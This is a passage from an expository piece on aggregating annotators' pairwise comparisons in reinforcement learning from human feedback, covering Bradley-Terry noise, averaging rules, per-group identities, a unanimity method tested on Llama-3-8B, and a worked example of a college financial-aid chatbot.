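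The condition that the final ranking should agree with majorities is also open to dispute. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), which examines what is lost by imposing the conditions, assumes this one. For the college students at β = 50, it means preferring the general answer, which has the lower average utility. Anyone who accepts the comparison of 0.1 with 1 has to reject the condition in such cases.

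### What annotator identities add

Shirali and colleagues defend the average on the grounds that comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each group's rewards for a prompt, and a sensible way of combining groups should ignore these constants. Suppose group 1 values two responses at 3 and 1, and group 2 values them at 2 and 5. A rule that favours the worse-off group picks the first response, because its lower value is 2 and the second's is 1. If we add 5 to both of group 1's values, the lower values become 2 and 5, and the rule picks the second. The totals rank the second response higher both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums give rankings that don't depend on the constants, and they choose equal weights because any others would need a strong justification.

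The argument rules out several popular alternatives, but it relies on the logistic curve to set the unit of each group's scale. If group 1's comparisons are noisier and its true values for the two responses are 6 and 2, the totals become 8 and 7, and the first response wins. Equal weights are fair only if the same amount of noise represents the same stakes in every group.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. An even split between two responses could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the people feel strongly each way. Asking each person to judge the pair twice distinguishes these cases, because indifferent people repeat their choice half the time and people with strong preferences nearly always do. Two judgements per person are enough to estimate how much the reward gaps vary between people, which allows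 a correction for the flattening of the curve. In a toy setting with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses, this correction moved the trained policy towards the responses with the highest average reward.

Suppose the college chatbot's developer knows which group made each comparison. At β = 1, the log-odds of the two groups' choices are 0.1 and −1, which equal the original gaps, and their weighted average favours the grant answer by 0.34. The same method works in principle at β = 50, but a poorer student then chooses the general answer only about once in 5 × 10^21 comparisons, too rarely for any data set to measure. Knowing the groups therefore helps only when people make mistakes often enough for the developer to measure the rate.

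If every group labels every pair, a developer can learn the average reward directly by keeping only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Suppose three groups favour a response at odds of 4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 4. When they all agree, the odds that they favour it are the product, 2 to 1, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the groups' reward gaps. But the groups agree only 16% of the time, so most of the labels are wasted. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any such direct method that finds the right policy must discard every disagreement. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the results, which uses all the data but costs more.

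A test of the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B used three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct preference optimization. The simulated groups followed the Bradley-Terry formula with a common unit, so the experiment could not test whether real groups share one.

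Some developers may not want to rank responses by average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first ranks higher under a rule that multiplies people's utilities together. They report that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which response ranks higher under such a rule, but that two are enough under mild conditions.

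### One developer's preference

A developer can also deny that there is anything to aggregate. Whitfill and Slocum's theorems, for example, concern only the developer's preferences. On this view, the developer writes guidelines, annotators apply them, and a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the annotators' comparisons then makes sense, just as averaging the readings of several thermometers does.

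Micha (2025), in a short paper also titled *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, like the one she wrote with Ge and others, describes this assumption of a shared truth behind noisy answers and rejects it where people differ in values or priorities. The assumption can be right for some prompts and wrong for others. Annotators who disagree about a tax deadline or misread a guideline are not expressing different values. When the question is whether a chatbot should bring up financial aid, a guideline can settle which answer annotators should choose, but whoever wrote it had to weigh the interests of the richer students against those of the poorer ones.

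The developer's view also requires annotators to report the developer's preferences instead of their own. If the college chatbot's developer wants poorer students to hear about the grant but collects clicks from ordinary users, the fitted reward reflects the users' Borda counts, whatever the developer prefers. Shirali and colleagues, who do want to serve the whole population, say a policy trained on the average should be treated as a decision-making tool, not as a statement of what people collectively want.
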